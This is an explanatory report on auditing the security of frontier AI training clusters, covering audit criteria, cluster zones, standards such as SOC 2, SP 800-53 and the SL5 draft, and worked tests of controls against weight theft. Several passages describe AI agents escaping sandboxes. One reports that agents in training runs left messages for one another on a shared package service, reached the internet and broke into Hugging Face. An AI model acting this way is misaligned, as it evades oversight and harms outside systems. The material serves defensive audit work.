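# Security audit standards for frontier AI training infrastructure

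## What a security audit of a training cluster is

Developers train frontier models, the most capable AI models, on training clusters. A training cluster is a set of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of machine learning), servers, networks, storage and management systems that work together to train a model. The largest have hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the training.

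In a security audit of a training cluster, someone independent of the people who built and run the cluster uses evidence gathered for the audit to judge whether its protections meet a written standard. ISO (2026), the international standards body, in its guidelines for auditing management systems, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and weighing it objectively against the audit criteria, which are the written requirements. This includes internal audits, which an organisation carries out on itself, so the definition only requires auditors to be independent of the work they examine. How independent they should be of the company is a separate dispute.

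*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI companies and calls for more independence, with third-party auditors who have deep access to non-public information. It divides the auditor's work into verification and evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim that the operator encrypts every stored copy of the weights. Evaluation measures or analyses how a system or an organisation performs, which an audit compares with a relevant standard. A cluster audit normally needs both, since an operator may encrypt the weights as claimed but protect the keys badly.

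### What an audit is not

Several other activities resemble an audit, and companies sometimes offer one as a substitute for another. Suppose a cluster of 50,000 accelerators is three months into a reinforcement learning run, in which the model acts, often by using tools and executing code, and receives rewards for results. The operator has a rule that an administrator can copy weights out of storage only if a second administrator approves. *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends such rules for security-critical tasks.

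In a penetration test, the operator hires people to attack this cluster and gives them two weeks to get hold of the weights by any route they can find. A successful attack reveals one vulnerability, which is valuable to know about, but a failed one shows only that this team found no way in with the time and starting access it had. An auditor can use the testers' report as evidence, but also checks controls they didn't test, such as whether anyone closes the accounts of staff who have left.

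A model evaluation measures the model rather than the cluster, testing for example how well it finds flaws in software or how often it ignores instructions. The results matter for security because a model that is good at breaking into computers needs stronger security around its training run. But they cannot show whether someone has copied the weights. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that evaluations of models in isolation, however rigorous, cannot support a company's safety and security claims, because risk arises from the interaction of software, hardware and the way people govern both.

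Certification is one possible result of an audit. A certification body audits the operator against a published standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate of conformity. ISO treats this as one kind of third-party audit, alongside audits by regulators, and has a separate standard for how certifiers must work. The certificate for the example cluster might cover the company's whole system for managing security, and a customer could not learn from it whether anyone had looked at the two-person rule. Some independent audits do not end in a certificate. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) describes the product of SOC 2, a format widely used by cloud companies and data centres, as an attestation report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on an organisation's controls.

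An incident investigation starts from an event, such as an alarm about an unusual transfer out of storage. Investigators work backwards to find out who did it, what was taken and whether the intruder is still inside. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends compromise assessments, which look for traces of an intruder when no alarm has gone off. An audit needs no event either, but it checks whether a cluster meets a set of criteria. The example cluster could therefore pass its audit with an undetected intruder in it. An intruder could also break into a cluster that met every criterion if the criteria were too weak.

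### The four zones of a cluster

An auditor has to know a cluster's parts to judge its protections. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides an AI data centre into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management. It adapts an earlier plan for scientific supercomputers from NIST, the US standards institute, which issued the analysis in July 2026 as an initial public draft, SP 800-239. The draft is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, and it covers only the computing environment. A parallel effort covers buildings, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff, which an auditor of a real cluster can hardly ignore.

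Training happens in the computing zone, which holds the servers with their accelerators, fast links between the accelerators in each rack, and a network connecting the racks. During training, the accelerators keep the weights, the training data and the gradients (the corrections calculated at each step) in memory packaged next to the chip. An intruder here could read the partly trained model or interfere with the computation. In a large run, the weights are split across many machines, which makes it harder to steal all of them from this zone. Guo and Tomlinson also describe two weaknesses of the accelerators themselves. If nobody clears a chip's memory after a job, the next user may find remnants of the data, and researchers have shown that attacks on the memory of graphics processors can badly degrade a model's accuracy.

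The data storage zone holds the same model in a form that is much easier to steal. Hardware in a cluster of this size fails daily and sometimes hourly, so a training run must save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights from which the run can resume. Each checkpoint is a whole model in files, so anyone who can read the storage can copy the model without access to an accelerator. The zone also holds the training data, much of it in object storage, which is a cheap way to store very large amounts of raw text, video and images. An intruder with permission to write there can alter the data before the model learns from it.

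People and data enter and leave through the access zone. It contains the systems that check the identity of users and administrators, the machines that move large files in and out, and, where the same centre also serves finished models to customers, the gateway that receives their requests. An intruder here gains a legitimate-looking identity and a way to take data out. Because model weights are large, the speed of the outbound link affects how long they take to steal. A hypothetical two-terabyte checkpoint would take under three minutes to leave over a link of 100 gigabits per second, but more than eighteen days over one capped at 10 megabits per second, long enough for someone to notice. Guo and Tomlinson mention such caps as an option for high-security centres.

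The management zone is probably the most valuable of the four to an attacker. Administrators use it to schedule jobs, configure servers, networks and storage, and decide which accounts exist and what each may do. An intruder who controlled it could give themselves access to the other zones. Most of the monitoring and logging also runs there, which is a particular concern for auditors because their evidence consists largely of logs that an intruder might be able to edit.

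Each server also contains a second, much smaller computer, called the server management controller or baseboard management controller (BMC), with its own connection to the management zone. It sits on the motherboard and lets an administrator check temperatures, cut the power or repair the machine remotely, whatever state the main operating system is in. It can also change the server's startup settings and install new firmware, which is the software built into hardware such as the motherboard, network card, accelerator and storage controller. Firmware runs beneath the operating system and with higher privileges, so security tools that run on the operating system may not detect changes to it.

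The usual way to fix an infected computer is to wipe it and reinstall its software. Malicious firmware survives this and can even survive a new disk, which is why Guo and Tomlinson put firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data centre. An auditor who examined only user accounts and operating system logs could pass a server that an intruder controls through its firmware. One defence is a hardware root of trust, an unchangeable component that checks each piece of start-up software before it runs. An auditor can ask for the records of those checks.

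### What has to be protected

Weights and checkpoints come first on most lists, for the reason already given. Stealing them also leaves the owner's copies in place, so no missing file would reveal the theft.

Training data are expensive to collect and clean, and some fall under privacy law or confidentiality rules. A model may memorise parts of its training data, so a leak of its weights may also expose data. Guo and Tomlinson observe that the opacity of models makes it hard to prove that a model has not memorised any.

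Algorithmic secrets include training methods, code, the settings that worked and the experiments that did not. The NIST draft notes that model owners need to protect their algorithms but gives little further detail. This seems to be a gap, because these secrets can leak in different ways from weights. A valuable technique may fit into one paragraph, so the cap on outbound data that would delay the theft of a checkpoint by eighteen days would have almost no effect on it, and an employee can simply memorize it. Protection depends on controlling who has access to the knowledge, much of which is in code repositories and internal messages outside the cluster.

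An audit also covers the integrity of the run, meaning that training produces the model its developers intended and not one that somebody has tampered with. Attackers can poison the data or insert malicious code into the software. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 case in which a malicious package got into the dependencies of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. Integrity is hard to audit because faulty hardware can also corrupt results. Some defective chips pass factory tests and later return wrong arithmetic without any error message, a fault that engineers call silent data corruption. An auditor should probably ask how the operator would tell sabotage from a bad chip, though the operator may not have a good answer.

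For the last asset, the danger comes from inside the cluster. A model in a reinforcement learning run executes code, and if its workspace has any path to the internet, other people's computers are at risk. Operators confine such models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep code from affecting anything else. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious actors can break out of such environments into the underlying machine, and they class AI agents as "insiders" alongside employees and contractors because the agents act autonomously. They say little about systems outside the cluster. Security audits were developed to check whether an outsider can get in or an employee can steal something. The auditor of a training cluster also has to check whether the model in training can get out.

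### From criterion to opinion

An auditor gets from a written requirement to an overall judgement in steps, and the two-person rule can serve to show them.

The criterion might be that no single person can copy model weights out of the cluster. ISO lists company policies, contracts, laws and industry standards among the possible sources of criteria. The control is the measure meant to satisfy the criterion, in this case a mechanism in the storage system that blocks an export until a second administrator approves it. Evidence is verifiable information relevant to the criterion. To gather it, the auditor reads the storage system's configuration, obtains the list of all exports, and asks an administrator to attempt an export alone while the auditor watches.

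Suppose the list has 40 exports in six months, and for three of them the requester and the approver were the same engineer using two accounts. This gap between the criterion and what the auditor observed is a finding. (ISO also uses the word for a favourable result, but in security work it commonly means a gap.) The operator records the finding in its risk register and makes someone responsible for the repair. The auditor forms an opinion last, after weighing all the findings together. The opinion may still be favourable, with a stated exception, if the three exports went to a backup inside the same building, but it should be adverse if one of them went to an unknown address.

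The value of the auditor's opinion depends heavily on how the criteria are worded. If the criterion had been "the organisation maintains a policy on the export of weights", the same cluster with the same 40 exports would have passed without a finding. A reader who hasn't seen the criteria learns very little from the statement that a cluster "passed its audit".

### Design, operation and time

A control can fail in its design or in its operation, and auditors test for each separately. The design of the two-person rule is faulty if the rule could not work even when everyone obeys it, for example, if one engineer holds two accounts or the backup system copies checkpoints by a route that requires no approval. Operating effectiveness means that the control consistently worked in practice. A well-designed rule fails this test if engineers switched it off for a week because the run kept crashing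 and they were tired of waiting for a second approval at night. Hardware on a training cluster fails every day, so the temptation to do this is probably strong.

An auditor can assess the design of controls at a single point in time but needs a longer period to assess how they operate, and the two types of SOC 2 report follow this division. Kahn Litwin's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* explains that in a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of controls as of a specific date. A Type 2 report also covers how effectively the controls operated over a period. Wolters Kluwer (2022) gives the usual period as six to twelve months, while Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* gives twelve months as common and eighteen as the upper end.

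The *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a witness's written statement on the US Department of Labor's website, sets out what a Type 2 report contains. Management describes the system and asserts in writing that the description is fair, that the controls were suitably designed and that they operated effectively "throughout the specified period". The auditor then gives an opinion on those assertions and lists the tests behind it and their results. The opinion provides reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty, and the auditor does not watch every day of the period. In a typical test described by the Cloud Security Alliance, auditors take a sample of employees who left and check that the company revoked their access and recorded doing so.

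On the example cluster, a Type 1 report dated 1 March could establish that the two-person rule was sound and in place that day, but it could not cover the week in May when the engineers switched the rule off. A Type 2 report for March to August could catch that week if the sample or the logs happened to show it, so customers tend to prefer this type. However, the auditor can only issue it after August. This delay matters more for AI than for most businesses, because by then the training run may be over and another, with a different model and different software, may have begun.

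Guo and Tomlinson consider snapshots poorly suited to AI data centres because models and data change so often, and they call for automated, real-time logging at every point where the system handles data. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. For example, a favourable finding on the two-person rule would expire on the day the operator replaced the storage system that enforces it.

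## The standards a cluster can be audited against

In 2026, an auditor assessing a training cluster has to borrow criteria from standards for other kinds of system or work from a draft. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres still lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices of their own. The candidate standards differ most in who chooses the protective measures. In some, the operator chooses them, and in others, the writers of a catalogue do. The rest prescribe no measures and name only the attackers that the protection has to stop.

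### Standards that leave the measures to the operator

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for how an organisation manages information security. The organisation must assess its own risks, choose controls and record its choices in a statement of applicability. An annex lists reference controls, but the organisation may leave one out if it gives a reason. For the example cluster of 50,000 accelerators, the auditor would ask whether the operator had considered checkpoint theft, what it had decided to do about it and whether it had done so. An operator that judged the risk from a single administrator to be small, and recorded why, might conform without a two-person rule.

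An auditor can test all of this because risk assessments, decisions and reviews leave records. However, the records mostly cover procedure, and how much protection those procedures provide depends on how well the operator understood its own risks.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses the controls that management has described against the trust services criteria, a set of broad objectives from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and management can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Management also chooses the controls meant to achieve these objectives. If it states that two administrators approve every export of model weights, the accountants can take a sample of exports and check that two administrators approved each one. But the examination won't cover the training cluster if management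 describes only the office laptops and the customer database. Customers who have the full report can see which systems and controls the accountants tested.

### A catalogue with blanks in it

NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls sorted into families such as access control and physical protection, leaves less to the operator's discretion. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, selects controls for low, moderate and high baselines according to the harm a breach would do. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, adapts these baselines, and FedRAMP High covers the most sensitive unclassified data. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that procurement rules and FedRAMP require government contractors to implement SP 800-53. Assessors therefore have plenty of practice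 with it.

Many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. The control on two-person approval reads "Enforce dual authorization for", followed by a blank for the commands or actions it covers. An operator could enter "deletion of backups" and satisfy the control without protecting the model weights. FedRAMP fills in many of the blanks itself, which makes results easier to compare, but its values are written for cloud services in general. Two-person approval is also optional in the catalogue and is not included even in the high baseline, so a cluster could meet that whole baseline and still let one administrator copy the model.

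The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix comes closer to the work of an AI developer. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives auditors numbered steps for each control. For example, the control on independent assessments is one sentence requiring them at least once a year. Under the guidelines, the auditor collects earlier reports, such as SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, and confirms that they covered the environments in which the company trains its models. The auditor also checks that assessments covered material changes, such as a new model architecture, and that independent auditors verified the fixes for earlier findings.

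Some of the steps are well designed to catch an operator who might mislead the auditor. For example, before sampling models, the auditor obtains a complete inventory of those the company developed or changed during the period and compares it with the logs of training jobs, where any model missing from the inventory should appear. Other steps are much vaguer. They instruct the auditor to ensure that a process exists and is adequate, and the alliance expects auditors to use professional judgement.

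The guidelines sometimes direct the auditor of a training cluster to the wrong evidence. One step is to verify that weights and checkpoints carry a digital signature and pass validation before deployment. An intruder could alter a checkpoint in the middle of a run, long before this check, and the developer might then sign the altered model in good faith. Another control requires security boundaries for AI agents, and its guidelines begin with the model's documentation and built-in safeguards, such as its tendency to refuse certain requests. Training is still changing that tendency during a reinforcement learning run, so an auditor of the cluster would learn more from the sandbox's network connections.

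### What the general standards miss

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, SP 800-53 and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrices, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well in the environments they were designed for, and that many of their controls remain a foundation, but that none were designed for AI training. Operators must either treat a cluster as an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls, which no one can assess on a consistent basis.

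The first of the six gaps the analysis identifies concerns the direction of traffic. Security in an ordinary data centre concentrates on the perimeter, where data enter and leave. In a training cluster, an enormous volume of traffic runs between the accelerators, over internal networks that lack points where an operator could inspect or block it. A control in SP 800-53 requires an organisation to monitor communications at its external boundary and at "key internal managed interfaces". An auditor who applied this control to the example cluster would have difficulty identifying such an internal interface, and the operator might have nothing to install there.

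The standards also leave a gap in detection and response. Monitoring tools that work on office networks may not keep up with a cluster's data rates, and stopping the run to investigate an alarm is expensive. At an assumed price of two dollars per accelerator-hour, halting the example cluster for a day would waste 2.4 million dollars of computing time. The standards require an incident response plan, but a plan can satisfy an auditor even if nobody would be willing to carry it out at that cost.

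Two further gaps concern the management zone and the hardware. One intrusion into the management zone can spread across the whole cluster, and the foundation wants operators to give the management network the highest class of protection. Few companies make accelerators and the other specialised parts, so buyers have little power to demand more secure firmware.

The foundation also finds that existing standards do too little to protect the integrity of checkpoints and control access to them. It recommends that operators treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. The last gap is physical protection against emanations, the electromagnetic signals that leak from working equipment and can reveal what it is processing. Operators have to worry about emanations when defending against a state's intelligence service, but data centre standards rarely require enough protection from them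 outside classified facilities.

An auditor should probably distinguish between these gaps, because only some can be closed by rewriting the standards. For instance, a revised standard could define a checkpoint as a critical asset or set an agreed name for the theft of weights, since there is currently no shared vocabulary for such incidents. New wording cannot close a gap that exists because the hardware lacks an inspection point.

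The foundation limited its analysis to clusters with a single owner and user. Guo and Tomlinson also consider shared centres, where tenants want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights from sabotage, and the operator has to protect the centre from malicious code that a tenant might bring in. Letting the operator inspect everything would help protect the centre but harm the tenants' and model owners' interests. They also discuss training across several sites, citing Microsoft, which links data centres by dedicated fibre. Attackers can then target the connections between buildings.

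Guo and Tomlinson's draft does not propose criteria to fill the gaps, because NIST intends it as groundwork for later guidelines. The parallel effort on buildings covers physical security. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026, and there is no sign so far of a revised version.

### Overlays from NIST

The foundation recommends starting from the high baseline of SP 800-53 and writing an overlay for training clusters. An overlay adapts a general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. According to NIST, an overlay's writers select controls from the catalogue, modify them for particular risks, add guidance on implementing them and can set values that the controls leave blank. Organisations can ignore NIST's overlays or borrow parts of them.

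The nearest finished example is SP 800-234, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), an overlay for high-performance computing, which mainly means scientific supercomputers. It tailors 60 controls and is designed to avoid slowing the machines down. An auditor could use much of it on a training cluster, since the two systems share much of their architecture. But it builds on the moderate baseline, one level below the baseline the foundation recommends, and its readers include university computing centres, which have far less to lose than a frontier developer.

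This overlay took about a year to go from public draft to final text. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group HPCSec-WG* (2017), a web page that NIST still updates, lists the public draft on 1 May 2025, a comment deadline of 4 August and the final text on 4 May 2026. If the AI data centre analysis moves at the same pace, its final version will appear around June 2027, and NIST will still have to write the guidelines.

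NIST has a second project under way, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems on 20 October 2026, because an executive order told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five use cases. Four cover the use or adaptation of language models, predictive models, single agents and groups of agents. The fifth, security controls for AI developers, is the most likely to help the auditor of a training cluster. For that use case, NIST (2025) proposes to link SP 800-53 controls to its existing practices for developers, if it has the resources.

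NIST began with a different use case, predictive AI, and is behind schedule. It had hoped to publish a first draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which proposes contents for a volume on method and an overlay for predictive AI. That outline was still the newest document on the project's page in October 2026.

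### Levels that name an attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, proposes five security levels. Each level corresponds to a more capable attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers that the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
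| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

A security level defines which attackers an operator must stop, and the operator chooses how. A control list requires specific measures, such as a locked door or a second approval, without specifying whom they would stop. The level is far more useful to an executive deciding how much protection a model needs, because people can meaningfully debate whether the model needs protection from foreign intelligence services, whereas nobody can sensibly decide whether it needs control AC-3(2).

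To verify a security outcome directly, an auditor needs someone to stage the attack. This is feasible at the lowest security levels, where a competent tester can imitate the attacker fairly well in a few weeks. At SL5, attackers have techniques years ahead of anything public, so nobody an auditor could hire knows what to try. Checking a specific measure is easier because the auditor only has to confirm that it is in place and works, for example that a door locks.

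A list of measures is easier to verify than a security level, but passing it proves less, because whoever wrote the list had to judge which measures would stop which attackers. When attackers improve, an unchanged cluster can drop from SL4 to SL3 and still pass the old checklist. Someone has to translate each level into measures and revise those measures as attackers get better.

### The SL5 standard

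The most detailed attempt at such a translation covers the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a preliminary draft, released as version 0.1 in March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security staff at frontier developers took part in the work, and the acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though this does not mean that they endorse the whole draft. Their involvement makes the requirements more practical, but it also means that some of the companies subject to such an audit helped write the criteria.

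The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. The attacker has years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose models are worth more for doing research than as products. The developer decides which models are capable enough to need this protection, and the draft calls these covered models. The draft also protects research secrets, the data that go into the models, and the outputs that a rival could learn from.

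All work on covered models takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated areas of that network that run only tested and digitally signed code. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place in confined environments outside the enclaves. These rules would exclude some common practices, such as reinforcement learning runs in which the model browses the live web. Each enclave must also sit in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make training across several sites infeasible, and list the problem among their open questions.

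The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, with 43 controls in ten families. Eleven of the controls cover networks and communications, and fourteen cover suppliers and the purchase or development of components. This reflects a decision to start with measures that take years to prepare, because an operator cannot add them quickly once they are urgently needed.

A cluster's facilities must meet a suitable subset of ICD 705, the rules US intelligence agencies follow when building rooms for their most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous enclosure, and windows and wireless devices are not allowed. An auditor can test many of these requirements with instruments. For example, shielded racks must weaken electromagnetic signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels.

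The hardware requirements are harder to meet. The accelerator must prevent its host server from accessing its memory, even if an intruder fully controls that server. Chip designers must build this in before production, and current chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation still depends on the server's main processor, and commercial makers do not claim that their products resist physical attacks. An auditor who applied the control today would record a finding that the operator could not fix.

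There are five sensitivity levels for staff. Screening recurs every 18 months for ordinary employees and every 13 months for custodians of the weights. Only custodians may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and even they may not be there alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet staff well enough to protect against states, since companies lack a government's powers of investigation. The paper raises the possibility of government help.

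A cluster that met all 43 controls would still not be at SL5. It would also have to meet most of the requirements of existing high-security baselines, and Thiergart and colleagues intend to build the complete overlay on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department standard that incorporates FedRAMP High. Version 0.1 has no controls from the catalogue's families on logging and incident response, and without them an auditor would have little to examine. Ten of the 43 controls consist mainly of an instruction to follow SP 800-161, a NIST publication on supply chains. The draft treats a misaligned model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the cluster as a distinct kind of insider. It contains no measures aimed specifically at such a model, although many of the defences against states should help.

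Government officials accredit the intelligence agencies' secure rooms, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager does the accrediting. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

### Two controls, from text to test

The SL5 overlay makes the general control for two-person approval, AC-3(2), more specific. The original control leaves the list of protected actions blank. Thiergart and colleagues leave the list partly open but direct operators towards actions that involve covered models and the cryptographic keys protecting them. When an operation involves weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian with the highest sensitivity level. Operators must enforce the rule through technology, not just a written policy.

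The auditor of the example cluster would first compare the operator's list of protected actions with the routes by which weights can leave storage. The list will include exports, but it may omit backups or the release of a decryption key, which makes an otherwise harmless encrypted copy usable. Any missing route is a design finding that the auditor can record before testing begins.

Next, the auditor asks staff to try three times to export a dummy file. An administrator tries alone, then with another ordinary administrator, and finally with a custodian. The system should refuse the first two attempts and accept the third. A cluster with the plain two-person rule from the previous section would wrongly accept the second attempt, because its storage system counts approvals without checking who gives them.

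The auditor then looks at how the system enforces the rule. In a split-key design, each person holds part of the key and neither can decrypt the weights alone. In an approval workflow, software requires two confirmations, and an administrator of that software may be able to lower the number to one. The draft allows both designs, but with a workflow the auditor has to extend the test to the administrators and the record of changes to the software's settings.

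The requirement for a custodian appears in the supplemental guidance rather than in the text of the control, so it is unclear whether it counts as part of the audit criteria. The auditor and operator should agree in advance and in writing that it does, or they will argue about it after the second export has gone through.

Control SC-7(10) is harder to audit because it begins "Prevent the exfiltration of information", which is an outcome and no easier to verify than a security level. Its second part requires tests at a frequency the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues turn the outcome into a measure by requiring hardware that limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit should be low enough that stealing the weights would take an attacker unacceptably long, even if nobody noticed the attempt.

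They give no figure, so the operator has to calculate one and the auditor has to check the arithmetic. Suppose the operator decides that copying out the two-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example must take at least two years. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits and two years is about 63 million seconds, so the limit is roughly 250 kilobits per second.

The auditor should question both the assumed size of the weights and the outbound limit. Developers can often store weights at a quarter of their original precision with a modest loss of quality, and a thief would probably be content with such a copy. Sending it out would take six months. If the enclave has two outbound links, each with its own limit of 250 kilobits per second, using both would reduce the time to three months.

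The limit also has to leave room for legitimate work. Language models produce text in tokens of about four bytes each, so 250 kilobits per second carries around 8,000 tokens a second. A thousand agents writing 50 tokens a second each would need more than six times as much. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the models' intermediate reasoning before the output leaves the enclave, or sending out only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. An auditor who finds a strict limit and a busy research programme should ask how the work gets done within the limit, because engineers under pressure may have opened another route for data to leave.

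The physical test is simpler. The auditor can send a one-gigabyte dummy file out of the cluster, which should take nearly nine hours. The auditor can also ask an administrator to raise the transfer rate limit through software, which should be impossible if hardware enforces it. These tests don't cover the encrypted disks used for larger transfers, and a single disk can hold the whole model. For those, the auditor has to check that the two-person rule lists moving a disk as a protected action.

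### Whether a certificate shows that a cluster is secure

Customers and officials may take a developer's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or clean SOC 2 report as showing that its training cluster is secure, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Intruders usually prefer the easiest way in, and an old account left open works as well on a training cluster as at a bank. Audits against general standards are good at finding such weaknesses, and the Foundation for American Innovation accepts that many of these standards' controls still apply. ISO/IEC 27001 can also address new dangers, because it requires the operator to assess its own risks, and a competent assessment at an AI developer would put the theft of weights near the top.

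A certificate's scope may cover the head office but not the cluster, which is presumably why the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors confirm that earlier assessments included training environments. Even when the cluster is in scope, the general standards leave gaps. For example, an auditor can follow every requirement without examining the traffic between accelerators. A certificate also does not specify which attackers the controls are meant to withstand, so a reader cannot tell whether they would stop a criminal gang or only an amateur.

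Defenders of general standards can reply that an overlay can add what a catalogue lacks, without discarding one that thousands of assessors already know how to use. This reply is convincing for gaps that are a matter of definition. An overlay can define checkpoints as critical assets, fill in the blank after "Enforce dual authorization for" and state which attacker it is meant to defend against. The SL5 draft does all of these to some extent, and its two worked controls are much harder to satisfy with empty words than the originals.

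An overlay is much weaker where the measure it requires does not exist. It can require accelerators that block a compromised server from accessing their memory, but operators cannot buy them yet. Thiergart and colleagues require screening of all incoming data for content designed to corrupt a model, but acknowledge that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The auditor can then only record the failure and judge whether a compensating control, a substitute measure that lowers the risk in the meantime, is good enough. The foundation also expects this, and wants overlays to document where accelerator networks need compensating controls.

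The reply also depends on overlays that are mostly unfinished. Of the three discussed here, the one for supercomputers is complete but is built on the moderate baseline, NIST's series for AI has no public draft, and the SL5 standard is a partial version 0.1. For now, a certificate under a general standard is reasonable evidence that a company manages ordinary security competently, provided its scope includes the cluster, but very weak evidence that the weights are safe from a state. A customer who needs to know whether they are should ask for the criteria themselves, including what the operator wrote in the blanks.

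## What the audit covers: the system boundary and the assumed attackers

Audit criteria apply only inside the system boundary, which contains the equipment, people, services and suppliers that an audit covers. US government practice draws this boundary around the system that needs an official's permission to operate. NIST's glossary entry *system boundary* defines it as all the components of that system, excluding any separately authorised system connected to it. FedRAMP's draft guidance for cloud companies uses the same definition.

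An audit has to exclude some systems, because nearly every computer connects to others and an audit of all of them would never end. An auditor can therefore correctly issue a clean opinion on a cluster whose most dangerous part lies outside the audit's boundary. In the example cluster of 50,000 accelerators, the storage system releases model weights only when two administrators approve. Suppose it gets its list of administrators from the company's identity service, which the office IT team runs and the boundary excludes. The two-person rule would pass every test, but anyone in office IT who can create two administrator accounts could copy the model without a second person.

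In a SOC 2 examination, management sets the system boundary when it describes its system. AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025) sets out the benchmarks for preparing and evaluating the description, so the accountants can object to a misleading one. But a description can cover only the company's chatbot, and leave out the training infrastructure, without being misleading.

For example, OpenAI's *Trust Portal* states that the company's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. Its latest SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, and the portal refers readers to a separate list of the products and services in scope. The announcements do not mention training clusters, so a reader would have to check the detailed scope before concluding anything about how OpenAI protects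 a model in training.

### A service on both sides of the line

Systems that the cluster shares with the rest of the company are the hardest to place inside or outside the system boundary. For example, training jobs constantly need software packages written by outsiders. An operator that has cut its jobs off from the internet can run an internal package service, which downloads packages, stores copies and distributes them. Engineers' laptops may well use the same service, since running one is cheaper than running two. The service is then connected to the training jobs, the office network and the internet.

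The cluster's auditor may treat this service as a separately authorised system and record only that a connection exists. The auditor of the company's office systems may include it as an ordinary tool and check its passwords and updates. Both auditors could be satisfied without checking whether a training job can get out of the cluster through the service.

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an article published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarises how AI agents in OpenAI's training runs misused a shared package service. In May 2026 the agents began leaving messages for one another on the service, and later that month they reached the internet through it. The messages were still there when a new model began training in June. In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI's SOC 2 audit period includes May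 and June, but if the package service lay outside the described system, an opinion on ChatGPT's controls could be accurate and still contain no information about the service.

An auditor and operator can handle a shared package service in three ways. They can bring the service inside the boundary, along with its administrators and every laptop that can write to it, but the audit then starts to expand from the cluster to the whole company. They can leave it outside and require the cluster to stay safe even if an intruder controls the service, which is difficult when the service supplies code that the cluster runs. Or the operator can give the cluster its own package service and review whatever goes into it. This last option seems best, although engineers will wait longer for new packages. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues similarly requires all outside data to wait in a physically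 separate staging area until it passes screening.

The same reasoning applies to identity services, backups and monitoring. For each connected system, an auditor can ask what an intruder who controlled it could do to the cluster, and what a training job could do through it. If either answer includes copying the weights, altering the run or reaching outsiders' computers, the system belongs inside the boundary or needs its own equally strict audit.

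### Dividing responsibility between companies

Other companies may own much of an AI developer's training cluster. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent accelerators from specialised GPU-rental companies called neoclouds, according to Nanos and colleagues. A typical rental arrangement has four parties.

| Party | What it usually controls | What the developer's auditor needs from it |
|---|---|---|
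| AI developer | The model, training code, data, user accounts and sandboxes | Full access |
| Cloud or GPU-rental company | Servers, networks, storage and management systems | Network settings and records of its administrators' access |
| Data centre landlord | The building, guards, power and cooling | Entry logs and a list of who can operate the cooling |
| Hardware supplier | Chip design and firmware | Notice of flaws and a way to verify firmware |

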